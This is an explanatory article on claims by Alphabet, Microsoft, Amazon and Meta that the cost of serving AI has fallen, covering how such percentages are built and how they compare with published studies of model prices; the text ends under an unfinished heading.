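# Big Tech claims of falling AI serving costs

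## What the companies told investors

On 29 October 2024, Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that it had cut the cost of running AI Overviews, the short AI-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. "In eighteen months, we reduced costs by more than 90% for these queries," said Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, on Alphabet's *2024 Q3 Earnings Call* (2024). This is the best-known claim of its kind. Alphabet has made several more since, Microsoft has made a series of its own, and Amazon and Meta have made similar statements.

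Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Each request adds to the cost of inference, whereas the cost of training a model stays the same however many people use it. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers usually bill outside customers at a published list price per million tokens. The serving cost is what the provider itself spends to run the model. Companies keep this figure private, and outsiders learn about it mainly through remarks like Pichai's, which executives make on earnings calls. On these quarterly conference calls, executives read out prepared comments on the results and then take analysts' questions. Securities law has some bearing on what they say there.

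### Why investors were asking

Concern about the cost of serving AI dates from the first months of ChatGPT. In February 2023 John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. He expected the cost to fall quickly and to be a problem for a couple of years at worst. But Google's search results are free and it relies on the ads beside them for income, so a much more expensive answer would directly reduce its profit.

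Other estimates from that winter differed a good deal. In the same Reuters article, the bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Google handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022, at a cost of about a fifth of a cent each. If a chatbot answered half of them in 50 words, the bank estimated, Google's yearly expenses could rise by $6 billion. That is about 0.36 cents for each of the 1.65 trillion answers, less than twice the cost of an ordinary search. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, arrived at $3 billion for adding ChatGPT-style AI to search, partly because Google designs its own AI chips. In December 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had put ChatGPT's average cost at probably single-digit cents per chat, though one chat can include many exchanges.

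Hennessy's ratio and the 90% cost cut Alphabet reported suggest, but do not establish, that an AI answer now costs about as much as a keyword search. The calculation assumes that an AI answer cost ten times as much as a keyword search in early 2023. But Hennessy was giving a round number for chatbots in general, and an exchange with a chatbot can run much longer than a summary at the top of a results page. Alphabet has never said that its 90% cut started from that ratio. Google also shows an AI Overview on top of the usual results, so even if an Overview cost the same as a keyword search, a search that produced one would cost about twice as much as a search that did not.

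### Alphabet's statements

Alphabet gave investors an earlier figure in April 2024, six months before the better-known one. Google was then still testing its AI answers, under the name Search Generative Experience, with people who had signed up through its Labs programme. On that month's earnings call, Pichai said the machine costs of these responses had fallen 80% since the feature first appeared in Labs about a year earlier, and credited hardware, engineering and technical breakthroughs. "Machine costs" is Alphabet's phrase for the computing part of the cost. The company has not explained on its calls what the phrase covers. It presumably includes electricity, but whether it also includes a share of the price of the chips and buildings is unclear.

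Google renamed the feature AI Overviews in May 2024 and began releasing it to the public. By the October call, Google was extending it to more than a hundred new countries and territories, and Alphabet expected it to reach over a billion people a month. The October claim was about machine cost per query, measured from when Google "first began testing AI Overviews". Eighteen months before the call was the end of April 2023, shortly before Google opened the test to the public, so the earliest costs may come from an internal trial. If the baseline in April was the same, the cost of an answer had fallen from a fifth of its starting level to less than a tenth in half a year. Pichai named the same causes as in April and gave no dollar amount for the start or end of the period.

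Pichai added that Google had made the saving "while doubling the size of our custom Gemini model", a detail that has been repeated less often than the percentage. Gemini is the company's family of AI models. A bigger model ordinarily needs more computing for each token, so investors could take the remark to mean that Google had not simply switched to a smaller one. Pichai did not say how he measured size, or which model the custom one had replaced. The text on Google's blog (Pichai, 2024) has the same wording, including the opening "we shared that", which implies that the company had already made the figure public.

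Google also said on the October call that LG AI Research, a customer of its cloud business, had cut the operating costs of one of LG's models by 72% using a mix of Google and Nvidia chips. This second cost figure is easily mistaken for a claim about Google's own services, but it covers only LG's costs for that model.

Pichai's next percentage for serving costs applied much more broadly. "We were able to lower Gemini serving unit costs by 78% over 2025," he told investors on 4 February 2026, on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). Gemini runs in Search, in a chatbot app that then had more than 750 million monthly users, in office software, and in the programs of outside developers who pay by the token. He did not single out any of these products or say which unit of output the cost was divided by, which could be a token, a response or a request. "Over 2025" most naturally compares the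 end of the year with its beginning, but it could also compare the 2025 average with the 2024 average.

Pichai also gave different causes this time, crediting "model optimizations, efficiency and utilization improvements". The list no longer included hardware, which had come first in 2024, and it now included utilisation, the share of the installed chips' time or capacity that does useful work. A company can lower its cost per answer by keeping its machines busier, without changing the machines or the model. These savings did not reduce the total bill. In the same remarks Pichai told investors to expect capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, and Alphabet reported that customers were now putting more than 10 billion tokens a minute through its models directly, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier.

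Pichai spoke about Search again on the next call, on 29 April (Alphabet, *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026). "We've reduced the cost of core AI responses by more than 30%," he said in the remarks Google published as *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). He was referring to AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, and credited "continued hardware and engineering breakthroughs". He did not say which responses count as core.

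Pichai measured the 30% reduction from an odd baseline, the cost of a response just after Google upgraded the two products to Gemini 3. AI Overviews got the new model in the last week of January, which makes the period about three months, and AI Mode had it by then too. If Gemini 3 was more expensive to run than the model before it, part of the 30% only offset that increase, and Pichai gave no figure for how the switch changed costs. In the same remarks, he said TPU 8i, a new Google chip for inference, had 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. That figure describes the chip, which Google had introduced only the week before, and doesn't measure what Google's answers cost in the first quarter.

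In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, dated 22 July, Pichai (2026) said Google had "reduced the cost of AI Mode responses to its lowest level since launch" through "engineering and hardware optimizations", while adding more advanced features. He gave no percentage, so the fall could have been 2% or 90%. "Launch" is also ambiguous, because AI Mode started as an experiment in Labs in March 2025 and opened to everyone in the United States that May. Use had certainly grown, with AI Mode passing a billion monthly users after Google took it worldwide in October 2025.

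Pichai's remarks on AI models and infrastructure on the call of 28 October 2026 contain no figure for serving cost, in the Chinese translation published as 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The 90% and 78% figures had come from the same part of earlier calls. Pichai promised more efficient versions of the newest models, which would help developers with speed and cost, and put direct use by customers at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, more than four times the level of a year before. The summary that precedes the translation gives no new cost figure either, but there could have been a remark about cost elsewhere on the call, for instance under Search, where the April and July claims had come.

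Search revenue drew attention that evening. An analyst asked why it was growing more slowly than the number of searches, and Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, answered that growth in AI Mode had played a part "because of the lower monetization we were seeing in AI Mode". Ehsan (2026) reported in *Google Admits Its AI Search Makes Less Money Than Regular Search* that Schindler ranked exchange rates as the larger cause and expected AI Mode to earn more over time. The shares still fell by almost 10% in after-hours trading. An AI answer that costs little to serve can still leave Google worse off if it earns less than the page of links it replaces.

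### Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Microsoft has mostly talked about output per chip. Its AI services run largely on GPUs, the processors that Nvidia and others sell for this work, and if it gets more tokens out of each GPU, it needs fewer GPUs for the same traffic. In January 2025 Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told investors that the price-performance of inference typically more than doubled with each generation of hardware, and improved more than tenfold with each generation of models because of software optimisation. Microsoft came closest to a claim like Alphabet's that April, when Nadella said that its cost per token had more than halved, without saying since when.

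In July 2025, Nadella said that software alone was yielding 90% more tokens from the same GPU than a year earlier. He was referring to the GPT-4o family, the OpenAI models that then made up Microsoft's largest volume of inference. This figure is often cited beside Alphabet's 90%, but it is a far smaller claim. A GPU that produces 190 tokens in the time it used to produce 100 uses about 47% less GPU time per token.

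In October 2025, Nadella reported that tokens per GPU had risen more than 30% within the quarter for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, two newer OpenAI models. In January 2026, he reported a 50% rise in throughput for the OpenAI models behind Microsoft's Copilot assistants, one of the company's largest workloads. He gave this as an example of work on chips, systems and software together, but did not give a starting date for the increase.

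Amazon's statements are about the AI chips it designs and rents out through its cloud business. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that Trainium2 gave 30% to 40% better price-performance than the GPU-based machines then on offer. A year later he said its successor, Trainium3, was 40% better than Trainium2 on the same measure. Price-performance is the amount of computing a customer gets per dollar, so these figures reflect Amazon's prices at least as much as its costs. The first figure compares products on sale at the same time, so it does not show a fall over time.

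Meta's nearest equivalent was a claim about its advertising system. In January 2026 Susan Li, its chief financial officer, said the company had nearly tripled the computing efficiency of Andromeda, which picks out candidate advertisements to show each user. The gain came from changing the model and letting the system run on chips from several makers, including Meta. Andromeda is AI, and Meta runs it billions of times a day, but it does not write answers, so its costs are a poor guide to the cost of running a system that does.

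| Date of call | Company | What the figure describes | Change | Baseline | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Alphabet | Machine cost of Search Generative Experience responses | Down 80% | First appearance in Labs, 2023 | Hardware, engineering and technical breakthroughs |
| October 2024 | Alphabet | Machine cost per AI Overviews query | Down more than 90% | Start of testing; 18 months | The same, with a model twice the size |
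| February 2026 | Alphabet | Gemini serving cost per unit, unit not named | Down 78% | "Over 2025" | Model optimisation, efficiency, utilisation |
| April 2026 | Alphabet, through Pichai | Cost of "core AI responses" in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Down more than 30% | Upgrade to Gemini 3 | Hardware and engineering |
| July 2026 | Alphabet, through Pichai | Cost of AI Mode responses | Lowest level so far, no percentage | Launch of AI Mode, 2025 | Engineering and hardware |
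| January 2025 | Microsoft | Price-performance of inference | More than 2 times per hardware generation, more than 10 times per model generation | Previous generation | Software optimisation, for the gain per model generation |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | Cost per token | More than halved | Not stated | Improvements from data centre to model |
| July 2025 | Microsoft | Tokens per GPU, GPT-4o family | Up 90% | A year earlier | Software alone |
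| October 2025 | Microsoft | Tokens per GPU, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | Up more than 30% | Within the quarter | Optimisation of its installed chips |
| January 2026 | Microsoft | Throughput of OpenAI models behind Copilot | Up 50% | Not stated | Chips, systems and software |
| February 2025 | Amazon | Price-performance of Trainium2 | 30% to 40% better | GPU-based machines on sale at the time | Own chip |
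| February 2026 | Amazon | Price-performance of Trainium3 | 40% better | Trainium2 | New chip generation |
| January 2026 | Meta | Computing efficiency of Andromeda, an advertising system | Nearly tripled | Not stated | Model changes and a wider choice of chips |

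## Working out what a claim measures

A company calculates a percentage like Alphabet's 90% by adding up some set of costs, dividing the total by the number of units of output and comparing the results at two dates. Its choices at each step can change the figure as much as the engineering does. Before comparing two such percentages, a reader needs to know which costs each one includes, as well as its unit of output, its baseline and the length of the period it covers.

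### Which costs the company counts

A company that owns its data centres pays for much of its AI computing before the first request arrives. It buys the servers, then spreads their price in its accounts over the years it expects to use them, as an expense called depreciation. Alphabet reported $21.1 billion of depreciation for 2025, up from $15.3 billion in 2024, for all its activities and not only AI. Electricity, networking and buildings add to the cost of each hour a chip runs. In the last quarter of 2025, about 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment, so a "machine cost" that covered only servers would leave out much of this spending. Google has published a study of the energy a Gemini prompt uses, but energy is only one of these costs.

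The figures probably leave out training and staff costs. The word "machine" seems to exclude salaries, and training costs don't rise with use. Alphabet's accounts also split hardware costs. Its *FAQs and General Information* lists depreciation under the cost of revenues, but on the February 2026 call the company also gave depreciation as a reason for higher research and development expenses. The costs outside serving are large. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shared AI research costs rose 71% to $7.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

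It is harder to tell whether a claim includes the cost of idle chips, which lose value even when nobody uses them. A company can divide the cost of all its chips by their output, which makes each answer more expensive when chips sit idle, or it can charge each answer only for the chip time it used. Pichai listed utilisation among the causes of the 78% fall in Gemini's serving cost, which suggests that this figure includes at least some idle time. He gave no such indication for the 90% figure.

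Depreciation also depends on a guess about how long servers will last. Suppose a server costs $60,000 to buy and $5,000 a year to run. If the company assumes it will last four years, depreciation is $15,000 a year and the total annual cost is $20,000. If it assumes six years, depreciation drops to $10,000 and the total to $15,000. The calculated cost of each answer falls by a quarter, though the server does the same work.

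Alphabet made this change in January 2023, when it raised the assumed life of its servers from four years to six, and that of some network equipment from five to six. This cut its 2023 depreciation by $3.9 billion and added $3.0 billion to net income. The change does not explain the 90% claim. It took effect about four months before the 18-month period began, so Alphabet presumably used the new lives at both ends. Even for a server with no running costs, moving from four years to six would cut the cost by only a third. In a comparison of 2022 with 2024, however, part of the fall would come from the accounting change. Conversely, if new chips made the old ones obsolete sooner and Alphabet shortened the assumed life, its cost per answer would rise in the accounts.

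### The unit, the baseline and the period

Alphabet has used "query", "response" and an unnamed serving unit, while Microsoft has mostly counted tokens. A query doesn't always require a new response, because a company can store an answer and show it to everyone who asks the same question. This lowers the cost per query without changing the cost of writing a new response.

Responses also vary greatly in size, so the average cost per response depends on what people ask for. In May 2026 Google began basing the Gemini app's usage limits on computing, taking into account the complexity of the prompt, the features used and the length of the chat, according to its *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*. In AI Mode a single question can set off several searches, and Google's head of Search expected Gemini 3 to run even more (Reid, 2025, *Google Search with Gemini 3*). Tokens are more uniform,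 but each output token takes more chip-time than an input token because a model writes output tokens one after another, whereas it can read many input tokens at once. If users start pasting in longer documents, the average cost per token can therefore fall without any improvement in the system.

The baseline for the 90% claim was the first testing of AI Overviews. Costs were probably unusually high then, because engineers had had little time to tune the system and few people were using it. For the 30% claim of April 2026, the baseline was the upgrade of AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3, which did not happen on a single day:

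- On 18 November 2025, paying subscribers in the United States got the option of using Gemini 3 Pro in AI Mode. Reid added that Google would soon start sending these subscribers' hardest questions to it automatically, in AI Overviews as well.
- In December, Google made the faster Gemini 3 Flash the default for AI Mode worldwide.
- On 27 January 2026, Gemini 3 became the default for AI Overviews worldwide, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported.

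Before January, a router was already sending the hardest AI Overviews questions to Gemini 3 (Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*). The 30% could therefore cover three months or a little over five, depending on the product and on which step Alphabet counts as the upgrade.

### The parts of the cost

The cost of a response is the product of a few quantities:

cost per response = tokens per response × chip-time per token × cost per chip-hour ÷ utilisation

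Chip-time per token is how long a chip works to process one token. Cost per chip-hour is the total of depreciation, electricity and other costs, spread over every hour the company owns the chip. Utilisation here is the share of those hours in which the chip is serving requests.

An invented example shows how the parts combine. Suppose a response has 500 tokens, each token takes 0.002 seconds of chip-time, a chip-hour costs $2 and the chips are busy half the time. The response needs one second of chip-time, which costs about 0.06 cents, or 0.11 cents including idle time. Now suppose that responses become 20% shorter, chip-time per token falls by 75%, a chip-hour becomes 25% cheaper and utilisation rises from 50% to 75%. The cost of a response falls by 90%, whereas the largest single change, the fall in chip-time per token, would have cut it by 75%.

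The causes Alphabet gave fit this scheme only loosely. "Hardware" can reduce chip-time per token or the cost of a chip-hour, and "model optimizations" can reduce chip-time or the number of tokens. "Engineering", "technical breakthroughs" and "efficiency" could refer to almost any kind of saving. The methods below are standard in the industry, but Pichai did not say how much each contributed to the savings he announced.

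The simplest way to cut the cost of an answer is to make it shorter. When Google updated its small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model, it described more concise answers as "a key factor in reducing token costs" (Google's *Continuing to bring you our latest models*). Shorter answers can also be combined with a lower price per token. Gemini 3.6 Flash, launched in July 2026, used about 17% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, and its list price was $7.50 per million output tokens, down from $9, according to The Next Web's *Google shipped three cheap Gemini models and a Mythos rival*. A customer would therefore pay about 31% less for the output of the same job. That may be the best case, since Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) gives Google's figure as "up to 17%" fewer tokens. The 31% is also a fall in price, and Google's own costs may have changed differently.

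Most of the technical methods reduce chip-time per token:

- A smaller model does less arithmetic for each token, and the chip has less data to fetch from memory. A sparse model, often called a mixture of experts, has many parts but uses only a few of them for any one token.
- Quantisation stores the model's numbers in fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 16. The chip moves less data and can often calculate faster, usually at some small cost in accuracy.
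- Batching handles many users' requests together. The chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory at each step of writing, and with batching one fetch serves the whole group. Larger batches can make each user wait longer.
- Caching keeps the results of earlier work. A system can store its processing of a long document or a standard set of instructions and reuse it, or store a whole answer to a common question and skip the model altogether.
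- In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens it accepts, so it needs fewer slow steps to write the same text.

Pichai said Google had doubled the size of its custom Gemini model while cutting costs, but he did not say what kind of model it was. If it was sparse and he was counting all of its parameters, its size could have doubled with little increase in the computing for each token, which would make the claim less impressive than it sounds.

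New chips usually cost more per hour but take less time per token, so the useful figure is performance per dollar, which combines the two. Google's TPU 8i delivers 80% more performance per dollar, so the same work costs 44% less. That saving applies only to work Google has moved to the new chip. If a quarter of it has moved, the average cost falls by 11%.

A company can raise utilisation by pooling chips between products or by running non-urgent work in quiet hours. Strong demand also raises it, without any engineering. In February 2026 Pichai expected Alphabet to be short of computing capacity all year, and in July he said it still was. But these savings are limited. Going from 50% to 75% utilisation cuts the cost by a third, and going from 75% to 100% would cut the remaining cost by only a quarter.

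### Converting to a yearly rate

Claims about different periods are easier to compare when converted to an annual factor, which is how many times cheaper something becomes in a year. The factor is the old cost divided by the new cost, raised to the power of 12 divided by the number of months between them. For example, a 90% cut over 18 months makes something 10 times cheaper overall, so the annual factor is 10 to the power of 12/18, or about 4.6.

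| Claim | Cost left, as a share of the start | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, April 2024: down 80% | 20% | About 12 months | 5.0 |
| Alphabet, October 2024: down more than 90% | Under 10% | 18 months | At least 4.6 |
| Alphabet, February 2026: down 78% | 22% | 12 months | 4.5 |
| Alphabet, April 2026: down more than 30% | Under 70% | 3 months | At least 4.2 |
| The same, with a longer period | Under 70% | 5 months | At least 2.4 |
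| Microsoft, July 2025: 90% more tokens per GPU | 53% | 12 months | 1.9 |
| Microsoft, October 2025: over 30% more tokens per GPU | Under 77% | 3 months | At least 2.9 |

Alphabet's two main claims, cuts of "more than 90%" and 78%, imply almost the same annual rate of decline because the larger cut covers a longer period. The rates may differ more than this, since "more than 90%" gives only a minimum. If the cut was 95%, costs would have fallen by a factor of 7.4 a year. The 78% claim gives the same annual factor under both readings of "over 2025", because each compares points a year apart.

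Annual factors calculated from short periods are unreliable. If Alphabet measured its 30% from late January to the end of the quarter in March, rather than to its late-April call, the period was about two months and the annual factor is nearly 8. The same 30% could therefore mean an annual factor anywhere from a little over 2 to about 8. Companies are also more likely to announce a good quarter than a dull one, and the pace may not last a year.

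The Microsoft rows assume that an hour on a GPU cost the same at both dates. This is reasonable for the 90%, which Nadella attributed to software running on the same GPUs.

### Where comparisons go wrong

Alphabet's claimed cost reductions of 90%, 78% and 30% can't reliably be multiplied together to conclude that costs fell to about 1/65 of their 2023 level. The first figure is for AI Overviews queries, the second for Gemini wherever Google uses it, and the third for "core" responses in two search products. None of the figures covers November and December 2024, and a saving in AI Mode at the end of 2025 could count towards both the 78% and the 30%. Multiplying the figures can also miss the increase in cost when Google switches to a more expensive model, if the switch falls between the end of one measurement and the start of the next.

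That jump alone matters for the 30% claim. Suppose a response cost 1 cent before the upgrade to Gemini 3 and 1.5 cents just after. A 30% cut brings it to 1.05 cents, still 5% more than under the old model. If the upgrade raised the cost by 43%, the later saving only returned it to its previous level. The saving is still real, since users end up with a better model.

A response can cost more to serve even when the cost per token falls. Many recent models generate a long chain of reasoning tokens before they reply, and these take chip time too. If the cost per token falls by 78% and the number of tokens per response grows fivefold, each response costs 10% more. The Gemini app now lets users choose between low, medium and high effort, and Google warns that higher effort uses up more of a user's limit.

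The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz made a different mistake with the 78%, taking it to mean "a 4.5x improvement in tokens per GPU hour". The arithmetic is right, but Alphabet reported cost per unit without saying that the unit was a token. If a chip-hour became 25% cheaper over the year, for example through newer chips, then tokens per chip-hour rose by a factor of only 3.4. If the unit was a response, and responses also became 20% shorter, the factor drops to 2.7. A shift towards smaller models would also lower Gemini's average cost, even if no model produced more tokens per hour than before. Tunguz also compared the 4.5 with Microsoft's 90% and concluded that Google was finding "massive efficiencies" in its chips and model design. But Microsoft's figure was for one family of models and counted only gains from software, so the gap between the two is weak evidence of which company has the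 better engineers.

Changes in the mix of models handling traffic are probably the hardest effect for an outsider to detect. Suppose a company runs a large model and a small one that costs a tenth as much per answer, and each handles half of the traffic. If the small model's cost is 1, the average is 5.5. Sending 90% of the traffic to the small model lowers the average to 1.9, a cut of 65%, although neither model has become cheaper to run. The shift may be good business, particularly if a router picks out the easy questions for the small model and users notice no difference. A change in mix can also hide progress, since the average may rise while every model gets cheaper if more people choose the expensive one.

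Google made a change of this kind in October 2026. On the 9th, it began removing access to the larger Flash and Pro models for people using the Gemini app without a subscription, leaving them only Flash-Lite. Subscribers to AI Plus, the lowest paid plan, were to lose Pro as well, on dates Google would email them. Google gives no reason, as Rijo also noted, and the change may have had more to do with selling subscriptions or the shortage of chips than with cost per answer. But the app has more than a billion monthly users, and Flash-Lite, which Google sells to developers for less than Flash, is presumably cheaper to run too. The average cost of a Gemini response may therefore have fallen that month without any technical advance. Google doesn't publish how its traffic divides between the models, so if Alphabet announces a lower serving cost for 2026, outsiders won't be able to tell how much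 of the fall came from this change.

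## Comparing the claims with market prices

Outsiders can track AI prices much more closely than AI costs because providers publish their list prices. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI released *The plunging price of thought*, a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman. It uses five benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, in maths, science and games of skill. The report found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% each quarter since 2023, or 13-fold each year.

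Emberson and Roodman measured a fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price a buyer can pay for a set level of performance, using whichever model and settings achieve it. Alphabet's best-known claim is about the cost of running one product, which was changing over the period, so the two rates are not directly comparable. The fixed-capability price appears to fall much faster, by a factor of 13 a year, or 98% in 18 months. Alphabet reported a cut of "more than 90%" in 18 months, which is a factor of at least 4.6 a year.

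An older rule of thumb is that the cost falls tenfold every year. In November 2024 the venture capital firm a16z described "an order of magnitude decline in cost every year", and Sam Altman gave the same rate in a blog post in February 2025. By cost, both meant the price that providers charge customers.

### Epoch AI's 2025 study

Epoch AI reported some far larger figures in a study published in March 2025. Ben Cottier and colleagues used six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, maths, coding and people's votes on which of two chatbots answered better. For each benchmark they set several thresholds, such as GPT-4's score. For each threshold, they kept only the models that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices over time, and used its slope to calculate the factor by which the price fell each year.

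Providers charge different prices for input and output tokens, so Cottier and colleagues used a weighted average of three parts input to one part output. In early 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, for a weighted average of $37.50 per million tokens. They left out reasoning models, whose price per token understates what an answer costs.

Prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The median rose to 200 when only data from January 2024 onwards was included. The factor of 900 appears to be for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. That trend line was fitted to only four models, all released within seven months. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, cost $0.12 in December. The price had fallen by a factor of about 60, and the 900 comes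 from extending the fitted line to a full year. Epoch AI itself warned that the fastest falls might not persist.

### The price of a whole task

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) got lower figures in *The Price of Progress* by pricing entire benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged for that model, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. This method counts the extra tokens that reasoning models write.

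In the March 2026 version of the paper, the price of a given score fell each year by a factor of 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on a set of competition maths problems and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. These figures are for models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. The paper summarises the yearly fall as a factor of 5 to 10, but the 90% confidence interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 2.4 to 11.5, and the one for SWE-bench Verified, which is based on 13 data points, includes the possibility that prices did not fall at all. Among models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest band.

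Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for finding slower falls than Epoch AI: they counted all the tokens a model used, they left out the early price falls of 2023, and they had many more models for each benchmark. The token count can explain only part of the gap. Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the cost of a whole evaluation, and the largest difference was between a fall of 400 times a year per token and 200 times a year per evaluation. Leaving out 2023 doesn't explain much of the gap either, since Epoch AI found faster falls after January 2024 than before. The larger sample probably matters more. Prices may also have fallen more slowly during 2025, most of which came after Epoch AI's data ended.

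The MIT team then tried to isolate technical progress by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the computing. For the best-value open-weight models, prices fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 a year on the maths problems. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, which they estimated at 30% a year, the researchers attributed the remaining factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and more efficient model designs.

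While the price of a fixed level of capability fell, the price of running whichever model scored highest at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, and the typical bill for running a benchmark stayed flat or went up. Newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A company that upgrades its product whenever a better model is released may therefore benefit little from the fall in fixed-capability prices.

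Jean-Stanislas Denain reached a similar range in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord had argued that recent progress depends on models using more computing for each answer, which would leave users with a lasting expense. Denain replied that the expense shrinks quickly, because the price of a given capability falls "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult maths benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each token cost more, but the total cost of reaching that score fell roughly threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

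Denain also doubted his own institute's 2025 study. He wrote that it did not cover reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to developers training their models with the tests in mind. Such training lets a small, cheap model match GPT-4's score without being as useful. If developers did this, the fall in the price of reaching a given score overstates how much cheaper useful work has become.

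### Average prices and list prices

Prices fall more slowly for a buyer who does not always switch to the best bargain. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how list prices depend on capability across hundreds of models, then tracked the price of a model of constant capability from month to month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, a factor of 1.7. Other ways of measuring capability gave factors from 1.4 to 2.4 a year. All of the decline came in 2025.

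Providers cut the prices of existing models by only about 7% a year, which explains very little of the fall in the price of a given level of capability. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly. Buyers gained because new models offered more capability at similar prices.

In Zhu's data, even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year, depending on the level, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's factor of 13. Zhu measured the price per token, while Emberson and Roodman measured the price per completed task, so a model that needs fewer tokens, like GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, improves only the second measure. Zhu also tried to estimate prices per task, but had data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest options and could not tell whether those prices rose or fell.

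*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models into price tiers and estimated how long input prices in each tier took to halve, without adjusting for quality. The estimates were 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, or factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. The fits are poor, explaining only 19% and 31% of the variation in prices, and flagship prices showed no clear trend. Sorting by price also tends to hide part of the fall, because a mid-priced model ($0.50 to $5 per million input tokens) moves to the economy tier once its price drops below $0.50.

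Some list prices went up in 2026. In May, Tunguz (2026) wrote that Google's AI was tripling in price each year and that the price of OpenAI's flagship had fallen and then risen again, while Anthropic's prices were flat or, for its most powerful models, lower. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost about $0.40 per million output tokens in February 2025, judging by its blended price, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cost $7.50 in July 2026, even after a price cut. But the newer model is far more capable, and Google now sells Flash-Lite as a cheaper alternative, so the two Flash models hold different positions in Google's range.

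According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents*, a reading list for company founders, OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Sol in September 2026 as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. A launch like this lowers the price of a given level of capability, but not the price of the flagship model.

List prices are also only a rough guide to what companies pay. Providers offer discounts for reused input, for work that can wait and for large commitments, and they rarely disclose the terms of big contracts. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026), which draws on usage by businesses and developers, warns that headline rates often give an incomplete picture. Zhu points out that if discounts grew over the period, actual prices fell faster than list prices.

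### Prices over Alphabet's own 18 months

The fairest comparison with Alphabet's 90% uses market prices from the same dates. The price table behind Epoch AI's 2025 study lists the cheapest model at each threshold at the end of April 2023 and in October 2024. The prices below are blended, per million tokens.

| Performance held fixed | Cheapest in April 2023 | Cheapest in October 2024 | Annual factor |
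|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | GPT-4, $37.50 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, $2.19 | 6.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo, $2.00 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, $0.07 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | GPT-4, $37.50 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, $0.13 | 44 |
| GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a coding test | GPT-4, $37.50 | Llama 3.1 8B, $0.10 | 52 |
| GPT-4's rating in Chatbot Arena, based on users' votes | GPT-4, $37.50 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, $0.07 | 66 |

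All five factors are higher than Alphabet's minimum of 4.6, but the largest is ten times the smallest. With GPT-4 as the starting model, the factor is 6.6 on one test and 66 on another, because small models caught up with GPT-4 much sooner on some tests than on others. The factor also depends on the end date. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched GPT-4's MMLU score for $0.18 in February 2025, so extending the first row by about three months would raise its factor from 6.6 to about 20.

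Google made the cheapest model in four of the five rows, so it was charging outside developers very little for answers at the level of early 2023 while reporting a slower fall in the cost of its own AI Overviews. These facts are consistent because the market prices are for a fixed level of capability, but Google changed the model behind AI Overviews. It doubled the model's size, according to Pichai, and presumably used part of its efficiency gains to improve the answers. A fixed-capability price also drops whenever any company releases a cheaper model that meets the standard, whereas Alphabet's figure depends on what Google does with one product.

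A closer match is the price of OpenAI's main model as it improved. OpenAI charged $37.50 for GPT-4 in April 2023 and $4.38 for the then-current version of GPT-4o in October 2024. That is a fall of 88%, or a factor of 4.2 per year, which is almost the same as the decline in cost that Alphabet reported. The causes could still differ, since OpenAI may have cut its profit margin.

### How price and cost come apart

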